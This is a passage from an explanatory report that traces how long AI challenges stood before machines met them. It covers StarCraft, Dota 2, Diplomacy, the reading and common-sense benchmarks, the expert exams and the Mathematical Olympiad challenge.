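where a larger p concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents. Suppose that p is 1 and the agent beats three old opponents 95%, 70% and 40% of the time. The weights are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, so it plays them in about 5%, 32% and 63% of these games. Most of the remaining games were ordinary self-play.

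Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in a simplified version of the game. A program that trained by self-play alone reached a high rating but won only 46% of games on average against whichever earlier version gave it the most trouble. Mixing in past opponents raised that to 71%. Adding both kinds of exploiter lifted the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Human data mattered more than any of these changes, since a program that had never seen a human game reached a rating of only 149. The program has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and random play almost never produces a working strategy.

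The full league ran for 44 days with 12 programs in training, each on 32 of Google's AI chips.

### Did AlphaStar win by clicking faster?

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar beat the professionals MaNa and TLO through better decisions rather than speed. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds to react.

StarCraft players objected that average action rates hide what matters. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts checked the recordings and found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds, and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved very little. AlphaStar was giving precise orders to individual units when it peaked, in the battle that probably decided the game.

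Korzekwa then measured 15 games between professionals. In combat the players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that it probably won through speed, though he found the question harder than the critics had suggested. He had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a fight, and he is not an expert player. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note conceding that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'.

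The second complaint was about the camera. Human players see one screenful of the map at a time and have to move the camera to see the rest, whereas the version that won ten games received data on everything visible anywhere on the map. The version that lost to MaNa had to move a camera, but it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the programs that had beaten him, and MaNa found a tactic that it handled badly. One game isn't enough to tell whether it lost because of the narrower view, the shorter training or the tactic.

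Vinyals and colleagues later trained versions of AlphaStar with different speed limits, and the results give DeepMind some support. Halving the limit barely changed the rating (1,536 instead of 1,540), and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392, possibly because the program spent its training on fine control instead of strategy. So strong play did not depend on extreme speed. But the experiment compared programs only with one another and used the later version's stricter limits, so it does not vindicate the January result.

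### Grandmaster, but not champion

DeepMind acted on the criticism. In its October 2019 report, also titled *AlphaStar*, the program used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. TLO, who had joined the project by then, approved the limits. The new version played all three races from anonymous accounts on Blizzard's European server, against people who had agreed that they might face it.

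| Race | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings fall in Grandmaster, the highest league. The server had about 90,000 ranked players, so these ratings put roughly 60 people above AlphaStar's best race and more than 200 above its worst. Vinyals and colleagues tested their rating method on TLO's recent games and got 6,334. AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0 in December, but his rating was higher than that of the version with human limits. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* accurately described AlphaStar as beating "all but the very best humans".

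Opponents also had no chance to study AlphaStar, because the games were anonymous. Players who thought they had met it posted recordings in which the opponent walled itself into its base or stuck with a failing plan. MaNa said in October that he could still spot weaknesses.

October 2019 is the best end date for StarCraft, because that version of AlphaStar reached professional level at something like human speed, as Vinyals had required in 2016. The challenge had then stood for 16 years since Buro's paper. The 21 years given by AI Impacts is a crossing time, measured from the game's release in 1998 to the win over MaNa. This figure is correct only if a bot could have beaten a beginner from the start, an assumption based on private conversations with people who write bots. AlphaStar left two harder goals unmet. It never beat a world champion in a formal match, though in November 2019 it won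 most of a set of informal games against Joona Sotala (Serral), the 2018 champion, at a Blizzard convention. It also never played from the screen image, which DeepMind had named as its eventual aim and which a 2016 survey of AI researchers had specified in its StarCraft question.

### Dota 2: from one player to five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

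OpenAI began with a reduced, one-on-one version of Dota 2. On 11 August 2017 its bot beat the professional Danil Ishutin, known as Dendi, on stage at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot had gone undefeated that week against several other top players, and commits the company to building a team of bots that could compete with the best human teams. People soon found ways to beat the bot. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, one trick was to buy two cheap items at the start, which made the human faster than the bot and allowed an early kill.

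On 5 August 2018, the team version, OpenAI Five, won a best-of-three match against five very strong players, four of whom had been professionals. It lost the third game after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both games it played at The International, first to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in 51 minutes and then to a group of Chinese stars in 45 minutes.

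A late rule change may have contributed to the defeats. In earlier games each hero had an indestructible courier to deliver supplies, and OpenAI Five's aggressive style relied on a steady supply of healing items. Observers complained that this was not real Dota, so about five days before the first game OpenAI began training with the normal single courier, which opponents can kill. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI denied that the change caused the defeats and attributed them to too little training, among other things.

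On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

### Self-play at scale

OpenAI Five used no search and no recordings of human games. It started from random play, according to OpenAI, and learned by playing against itself. It did not need a league like AlphaStar's, although it played 20% of its games against older versions of itself to avoid cycling through the same strategies.

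*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program in which five copies of one neural network control the five heroes. About seven times per second, each copy receives some 16,000 values describing the visible game and picks an action. Wins are too rare to learn from at first, so the program also receives small rewards for things like collecting gold, minus the other team's rewards. After each stretch of play, training makes actions that turned out better than expected slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely.

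The difficulty is that an action may pay off only minutes later. A game takes about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. How far ahead the program counts rewards depends on its discount factor γ, which shrinks the value of a reward slightly for every step of delay. Berner and colleagues express this as a horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the length of a step. With steps of 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. Lengthening it to between six and twelve minutes made a trained program play better still.

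Researchers had expected such long delays to require a new kind of algorithm, perhaps one that planned at several levels. OpenAI (2019) reports that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". By April 2019 the program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000 the previous August. The April version beat the August version in 99.9% of games, though under rules that the August version had not trained on.

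Much of that computing went into adapting to changes during training. The game's publisher kept altering the rules and OpenAI kept extending the program, so its engineers repeatedly transferred the trained network to a new version instead of starting again. Afterwards they trained a new program from scratch under the final rules. With two months of training and about a fifth of the computing, it won over 98% of games against the version that had beaten OG.

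### The public trial and the missing heroes

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the program. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play properly began. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, still 99%. The 42 defeats came from 29 teams, so some teams won more than once, and players had only four days to find a weakness. Even so, no other program in this history of games faced so many opponents in public.

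The restricted rules are a bigger reservation. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and banned items that let a player control several units at once. Human-written scripts bought its items and controlled its courier. There are about 4.9 million ways to draw two teams of five from 17 heroes, compared with about 22 quadrillion from 117. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the system's play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match.

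OpenAI had described the full game in 2017 as having a hundred heroes and hundreds of items. OpenAI Five did not meet the challenge by that description, and OpenAI retired it from competition after the match. The restricted version of Dota 2 stood as a challenge for 20 months, from August 2017 to April 2019. The unrestricted game is best treated as a censored case, since no later program seems to have beaten a champion team at it.

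### Diplomacy: a game of talking

Diplomacy adds conversation, which all the other games left out. Seven players each control one of the powers of Europe before the First World War. Before each turn they negotiate in private, though nothing obliges them to keep their promises, and then everyone's orders take effect at once. There are no dice, and all armies are equally strong, so a player can hardly advance without help from someone else.

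In 1988 Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann described Diplomat, a program that negotiated in a formal language rather than English. For the next three decades, most programmers avoided negotiation in English by building bots that played without talking or with a small fixed vocabulary. In 2019 *No-Press Diplomacy*, by Philip Paquette and colleagues, introduced the first neural network to learn the silent version of the game from more than 150,000 human games.

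Researchers at Facebook, later Meta, then took up the game, including Noam Brown, who had helped build Pluribus. Self-play had a new weakness here, because a program that learns only from copies of itself can settle on habits that work well among the copies but that human players don't share. Humans won't cooperate with a program that behaves so strangely.

Meta's answer was Cicero, which the company announced in *Science* in November 2022. Before each message, it works roughly as follows:

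1. It predicts what each player is likely to do, from the board and the conversation so far, based on how people have played.
2. It adjusts those predictions towards moves that would serve each player better.
3. It picks its own orders, along with the orders it would like the other player to give.
4. A language model writes a message that fits those orders.
5. Filters throw out messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

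The second step is how Cicero stays close to human behaviour. If people choose an action a with probability τ(a), and its expected value is Q(a), the planner gives it a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where λ sets how strongly the planner sticks to human habits. Say that people choose the first of two moves 80% of the time, and that the moves are worth 0.3 and 0.5. With λ at 1, the planner still chooses the first move 77% of the time. With λ at 0.1, that falls to 35%, because the value of the second move counts for more.

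For the fourth step, Meta's team used software to label each message in recorded conversations from over 40,000 online games with the moves its sender seemed to have in mind. The language model learned to write messages that matched given moves. This let the planner control what Cicero talked about, which a language model alone would not have done reliably.

### Top tenth, but no champion

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game.

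Cicero did not beat a champion, because nobody arranged such a contest, which is hard to do in a seven-player game. Its league opponents varied in ability, and the quick format gave them less time to build trust or notice odd messages. Andrew Goff, a former world champion, advised the project rather than playing against Cicero.

The program also connected talk only to the moves of the current turn and had no model of how a lie now might lose it an ally later, a limit that would matter more against the best players. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them through better tactics, but it was weak at deception and persuasion. This makes the result less impressive as a test of negotiation, which was the reason for choosing Diplomacy.

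The evidence is stronger for the version of Diplomacy played without conversation. In late 2022, Meta's researchers reported a 200-game tournament in which two of their programs finished first and third in the ratings, in a field with 62 people who ranged from beginners to experts. For the version with conversation, no result published since then seems to include a win over a champion.

### Years of neglect and years of effort

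How long the three games stood as challenges depends heavily on which clock is used. For Diplomacy, the second clock starts in October 2020, with the first paper on the game from Meta's team, because Meta made no announcement like DeepMind's. The team had started work about a year earlier.

| Game | Early start | Laboratory's commitment | Result | From early start | From commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
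| StarCraft | Buro's paper, 2003 | November 2016 | AlphaStar at Grandmaster level, October 2019 | 16 years | 3 years |
| Dota 2, restricted | Game's release, 2013 | August 2017 | Win over OG, April 2019 | 6 years | 20 months |
| Diplomacy | Diplomat, 1988 | October 2020 | Cicero in the top tenth, November 2022 | 34 years | 2 years |

The longer times were clearly due in part to neglect. The 2011 StarCraft contest drew 18 entries, some by one person and one by a university class. The organisers ran it on 20 laboratory computers, and the main prize was a signed copy of a video game. By contrast, the AlphaStar paper has 42 authors, and AlphaStar's final league used 384 AI chips at once.

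But money would not have been enough to meet these challenges in 2003. The fastest supercomputer of that year, Japan's Earth Simulator, ran at about 36 trillion calculations per second. At that speed, OpenAI Five's training would have taken nearly 60 years, and even the repeat run, which needed less computation, would have taken more than 11. The neural networks that all three projects relied on became practical only after about 2012. Neglect probably accounts for a few of the 13 years before DeepMind took up StarCraft, and slow hardware and missing methods for most of the rest. Diplomacy also required language models that could hold a conversation, which came later still.

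The short times should also be read with caution because companies tend to take on a challenge when they think they have a chance. They rarely publicise projects that fail, so the last column leaves out any failed attempts. But neither DeepMind nor OpenAI seems to have thought its game was easy. Vinyals said in 2016 that a professional was a long way off, and OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it seemed beyond the methods of the time.

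## Reading-comprehension and common-sense tests, 2011 to 2021

The Diplomacy program Cicero relied on a language model, a type of program that had improved very quickly since 2018. Researchers tracked that improvement with tests of reading and common sense. Machines reached the human score on four of the best-known tests, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and SuperGLUE, between nine and 28 months after release. An older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, stood for about eight years. Machines used the same method to beat all five tests except SQuAD 1.1, so the short times are weaker evidence of a general speed-up than they seem.

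### What the tests asked

Hector Levesque published the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. A typical item gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and asks what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that ignores the changed word should be right only half the time. Levesque assumed that a program would need common sense to do better.

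People were supposed to score close to 100% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) got 92.1% right in a 2015 study. Two of the challenge's creators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote the paper. Six programs entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions, not much better than chance.

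SQuAD, from Stanford University, tests reading. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from a paragraph explaining that precipitation "falls under gravity".

A program gets credit for an exact match, and partial credit through a score called F1:

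F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the program's words that are in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the program gave. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program answers "monsoon trough", P is 1 and R is 0.5, because the scoring ignores "the". F1 is then 0.67.

SQuAD 2.0 followed in June 2018. Programs had learned to pick whatever phrase looked most like an answer, so Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added over 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraphs don't answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A program asked for the treaty's name should decline to answer, but the Act looks like a plausible answer. The best program they tried scored 66.3, while one that always declined would have scored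 48.9.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward programs that handle many language tasks rather than one. It averages scores from nine tests. Several of them are about *entailment*, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one item, the program reads that the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve has died of lung cancer, and has to decide whether it follows that Reeve had an accident. The right answer is no because, although he did have one, the text doesn't mention it.

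By the next spring, programs had little room left to improve on GLUE. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) replaced it with eight harder tests and two diagnostic ones that don't count towards the score. They left out tasks that a strong program of the time already did well. In one sample item, the program reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses between two possible causes: the sun was rising, or someone had cut the grass.

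### BERT and pretraining

The first SQuAD program scored 51.0, using features its designers had chosen by hand. Within months, neural networks using *attention* had passed 70. A network with attention calculates how relevant each word is to every other word, then gives the relevant ones more weight. A SQuAD program can use attention to match words in the question with words in the paragraph.

Most of these networks still learned each task largely from examples of that task. *Pretraining* first trains the network more generally, on ordinary unlabelled text. OpenAI's GPT was an early success in 2018. That October, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google went further with *BERT*.

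BERT is built almost entirely from layers of attention. It was trained on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and has the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. The network is also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

Adapting the network to a particular test then takes one small extra layer and at most an hour on a Google AI chip. For SQuAD, the network turns word *i* of the paragraph into a list of numbers, T_i. The extra layer learns two more lists, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The score for an answer running from word *i* to word *j* is

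S·T_i + E·T_j,

and the program picks the stretch with the highest score.

Devlin and colleagues reported record results on eleven tasks at once. Four of the comparisons were:

| Test | Best earlier result | BERT | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| GLUE | 72.8 | 80.5 | 87.1, measured in 2019 |
| SWAG (choosing how a scene continues) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 for an expert |

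Using the words on both sides of a word, rather than only those to the left, raised a smaller BERT's score on SQuAD's practice set from 77.8 to 87.9. Both versions were trained without the passage-order task.

Machines took another year to do well on Winograd sentences. In 2018, programs based on BERT did no better on GLUE's version of them than a program that always gave the most common answer. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% on the original sentences by training BERT further on similar ones. That November another team reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They had trained it on WinoGrande, a collection of about 40,000 Winograd-style sentences written by crowdworkers.

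### Standing times, and why they overlap

| Test | Release | Human score | Machine result | Standing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 2011 | 92.1% | 90.1%, November 2019 | About 8 years |
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | June 2016 | 82.3 | Above it by June 2018 | 2 years at most |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 91.2 | 91.7 by October 2018 | About 28 months |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | June 2018 | 89.5 | Just above it, March 2019 | 9 months |
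| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | 88.4, early July 2019 | About 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 89.9, 29 December 2020 | 19 months |

The Winograd date is slightly generous because the machine scored two points below the crowdworkers, though on 273 sentences a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The SQuAD 2.0 result was nearly a tie, but by June 2021 the best system on Stanford University's leaderboard had reached 93.2. The GLUE figure counts from the test's release. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured the first human score for the whole of GLUE in May 2019, and that score stood for about six weeks.

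Pretrained networks of the BERT type met the SQuAD 2.0, GLUE, Winograd and SuperGLUE challenges in under two years. These results are closer to one success than four, because they came from the same type of network and the tests share material. GLUE includes Winograd sentences and questions adapted from SQuAD, and SuperGLUE reuses two of GLUE's tests. An average or chart that combines these tests should not treat them as independent.

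Release dates also explain much of the difference in how long the tests stood. When BERT appeared, the Winograd challenge was seven years old and SQuAD 2.0 was four months old. SuperGLUE is the most informative of the tests that were passed quickly, because its designers knew about BERT and picked tasks that it did badly. It still lasted only 19 months before a larger network of the same kind passed it. That model, Microsoft's *DeBERTa* (2020), had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 340 million in the larger version of BERT.

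### An easy human bar

"Human level" on these tests meant the level of crowdworkers who were new to the task. On GLUE, Nangia and Bowman gave each worker brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 items. They called the result a conservative estimate. On one GLUE task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, BERT beat the workers by about 13 points. BERT had trained on 364,000 examples, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched the official answers.

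On items where all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Expertise also made a difference. The crowdworkers scored 66.4 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, while linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

The scoring method can change the human score even more. For the original SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues took one worker's answer to each question and marked it against the other workers' answers. Most mismatches were about whether to include an inessential word, which hardly counts as misreading. This gave a human F1 of 86.8 on the first version's test set and 90.5 on its practice set. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, used a different method and reported a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD. By that measure, machines would have met the challenge much earlier than October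 2018.

SuperGLUE's result depends heavily on one weak human baseline. *DeBERTa* beat the human score on only three of the eight tests. Its biggest lead, about nine points, was on MultiRC, where the task is to mark each proposed answer to a question as true or false. Without MultiRC, people would have scored 93.1 and *DeBERTa* 91.9. Declerck and colleagues note that nobody reported what the MultiRC workers earned, and they found mistakes in the answer key. On a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false, so a person could do well on that item only by luck.

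*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) put people back ahead, by 88.7 to 87.6, using a geometric mean, which penalises very low scores. The result reverses because the calculation also includes the two diagnostic tests, on which DeBERTa was weak, not because of the change of average. On the eight tests that officially count, an improved DeBERTa system from January 2021 leads under either kind of average. December 2020 is therefore the right end date by SuperGLUE's own rules, though those rules set a low bar. Declerck and colleagues add that nobody had run better comparisons, and that these might still have favoured the machines.

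### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A more serious doubt is that programs could pass these tests without understanding what they read. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a distracting sentence to each SQuAD paragraph. The sentence did not change the answer or mislead people, but it lowered the average F1 of sixteen published programs from 75 to 36. When the added text could be an ungrammatical string of words, four programs averaged 7.

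BERT had a similar weakness on entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but the two sentences use nearly the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that programs were answering yes whenever the words overlapped. In the training examples for MNLI, the largest entailment test in GLUE, that shortcut gives the right answer 2,158 times and the wrong one 261 times.

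They therefore wrote 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which the shortcut gets wrong. Four programs that did well on MNLI, including BERT, were right less than 10% of the time on most kinds of pairs in that half. BERT got none right when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Guessing would have scored about 50%, so these results are strong evidence that the programs relied on the shortcut.

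The Winograd challenge was supposed to rule out such shortcuts, but an earlier study found that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls on a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. Those 37 sentences are too few to explain a score of 90%, but Kocijan and colleagues have a broader objection to their own test. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so. Networks trained on enormous amounts of text solved the sentences some other way, and models that picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for it.

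The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in an email in February 2011, saying he expected the challenge to produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would find a way to meet the challenge, and Kocijan more or less did. The paper concludes that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense.

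### Did harder versions settle it?

The main reply to these doubts is that later programs also passed tests designed to block the shortcuts. The best example is SQuAD 2.0, which programs met after only nine months even though two of its three authors were Jia and Liang, who had fooled the earlier programs. The specific weaknesses could also be repaired. Programs trained on paragraphs with distracting sentences were less easily misled by them, and McCoy and colleagues found that adding trick pairs to the training examples reduced BERT's problem. They blamed the training examples more than the network itself.

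The reply only partly succeeds for Winograd sentences. WinoGrande used software to remove items that word associations gave away. The best score on the filtered test rose from 79.1% to 91.3% by 2021, still below the human score of 94%. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of the remaining items were easy or badly written. In one, the reader must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square after reading about "round tables" and a "square tablecloth".

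Models did rely on shortcuts from 2017 to 2019, and better training removed at least some of them. Kocijan and colleagues judged models up to 2022, so their verdict shouldn't be applied to the much stronger ones that followed. None of this changes the end dates in the table. No one set a pass mark for common sense itself, so the 2019 date applies only to resolving pronouns.

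## Expert exams and contest mathematics, 2019 to 2026

As language models approached the human score on SuperGLUE, researchers began building tests from questions that only trained people can answer. They released MMLU in 2020, MATH in 2021, GPQA in 2023, FrontierMath in 2024 and Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. Models passed the expert score on MMLU 39 months after its release, on MATH after 42 months and on GPQA after ten. A model scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath 22 months after the test's release, while the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam are still well below the maximum. An older challenge, to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, stood for just under six years, although no system seems to have met its original rules.

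### Five exams and their human scores

| Test | Release | Expert score | Best model at release | Latest score | Standing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8%, estimated | 43.9% | 90.2% in 2025 | 39 months |
| MATH | March 2021 | 90%, from one medallist | 6.9% | Above 97% in 2025 | 42 months |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 69.7% on the Diamond subset | 39% | 96.0% on the Diamond subset | 10 months |
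| FrontierMath | November 2024 | None for the whole test | Under 2% | 97.6% on the hardest tier | 22 months to this score, with no agreed bar |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | None | 13.4% | 65.0% with tools | Open after 22 months |

The latest scores for GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam come from OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The 65.0% is the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. Companies have mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

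MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from astronomy to international law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote the test, estimated its expert score from the marks of top candidates in the real exams, and guessed where they had no marks. Google's Gemini Ultra slightly exceeded the estimate in December 2023 with 90.0%, but it worked through each question 32 times and used the majority answer when enough of the attempts agreed. Under the usual procedure it scored 83.7%. Lee gives 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, so allowing only one attempt per question would add roughly a year to the time the challenge stood.

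MATH, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from school contests. A few university students each tried 20 of them. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%, losing marks to small arithmetic errors. Models passed 40% after 15 months and 90% after 42. Twenty problems are too few to measure either student's ability to within about ten percentage points.

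GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Other specialists in the same field as the question got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question. Most companies now report scores on the Diamond subset of 198 questions, on which experts hired by OpenAI scored 69.7%.

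Models passed the experts on GPQA after ten months, but the test took much longer to saturate. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" because of this slow saturation. The five best models in OpenAI's table now score between 93.7% and 96.0%, which gives about 0.93 out of 1 on the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues.

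FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Every problem has an answer that a program can check, usually a number or a formula. Epoch added the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025. That year it also tested about 40 mathematicians, in eight teams, on 23 of the easier problems. The teams averaged 19% in four and a half hours, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%. Measured against the team average, the challenge stood for about half a year, but the teams had little time and many of the problems lay outside their specialities.

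About 1,000 specialists supplied the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which cover more than 100 subjects. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the low scores at release. No one person could answer more than a small part of the exam, and nobody has tested a panel of experts on all of it. Without a human score for models to match, the exam can count as open only in the sense that their scores are far below the maximum.

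### What moved the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues did not think that bigger models alone would master MATH. In 2021 they extrapolated the trend in scores with model size and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to score 40%, compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3.

That August Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on both tests, published the forecasts from a contest he had commissioned. The forecasters' central estimates for June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they were so optimistic. They overestimated progress on a test of how well image recognition withstands tampering, expecting 70.4% when the best system reached 66.6%.

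The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a version of its PaLM language model with further training on scientific papers and web pages full of formulas. All the models below wrote out their solutions step by step:

| Model | Parameters | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common of many answers | 540 billion | 50.3% |

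The small Minerva beat a PaLM 67 times its size, so mathematical training mattered more than scale, although the largest Minerva more than doubled the small one's score. Voting helped because correct solutions all end in the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to end in different answers. Hendrycks and colleagues may well have been right about plain scaling, since Google also used mathematical training and voting.

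The next jump came from training models to reason. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning made reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, and the model could spend longer on harder questions. It scored 94.8% on a sample of MATH problems, where GPT-4o had scored 60.3%, and about 77% on GPQA's Diamond subset. Both results passed the expert scores, and OpenAI announced them on the same day, so GPQA, which came out 32 months after MATH, stood for 32 months less.

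Tools also account for some of the gains, though it is hard to say how much. Epoch AI's standard FrontierMath setup lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, on each problem. In some runs, models could also search the web. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the hardest tier. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 38%.

### The Olympiad and its original rules

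The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. They must write full proofs for six problems, three in each of two sessions lasting four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Daniel Selsam, who helped found the IMO Grand Challenge, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that IMO problems were the hardest "that smart people can be taught to solve somewhat reliably".

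The start date is 7 September 2019, when Leonardo de Moura posted the challenge on a forum for users of Lean, as de Moura (2019), in *IMO Grand Challenge*, shows. Lean, which he created, is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The IMO Grand Challenge page first states the goal in one line: "build an AI that can win a gold medal in the competition." It then proposes these rules:

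- The system receives the problems in Lean and must answer in Lean, with no partial credit.
- Lean must be able to check each proof within ten minutes.
- The system gets the same time as the students, on any amount of hardware, without the internet.
- Its makers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest, in a form that others can easily reproduce.

Google DeepMind (2024) scored 28 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. Its AlphaProof system worked in the formal proof language Lean, and a separate program handled geometry. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, and the company did not release it.

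A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level with 35 points each. Their models wrote ordinary mathematical prose within the students' time limits. The official judges graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the model's developers credit longer thinking time and reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check.

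Systems that used Lean came closer to the proposed rules but still missed them:

| System | Contest | Result | Proofs in Lean | Students' time limit | Open source beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28, silver | Except geometry | No | No |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35, gold | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's model | 2025 | 35, gold | No | Yes | No |
| Aristotle | 2025 | Gold equivalent | Except geometry | Not reported | No |
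| Seed Prover | 2025 | 30, silver | Except geometry | No | No |
| dots-note-3.0 | 2026 | 42, perfect | Not reported | A set deadline | No |

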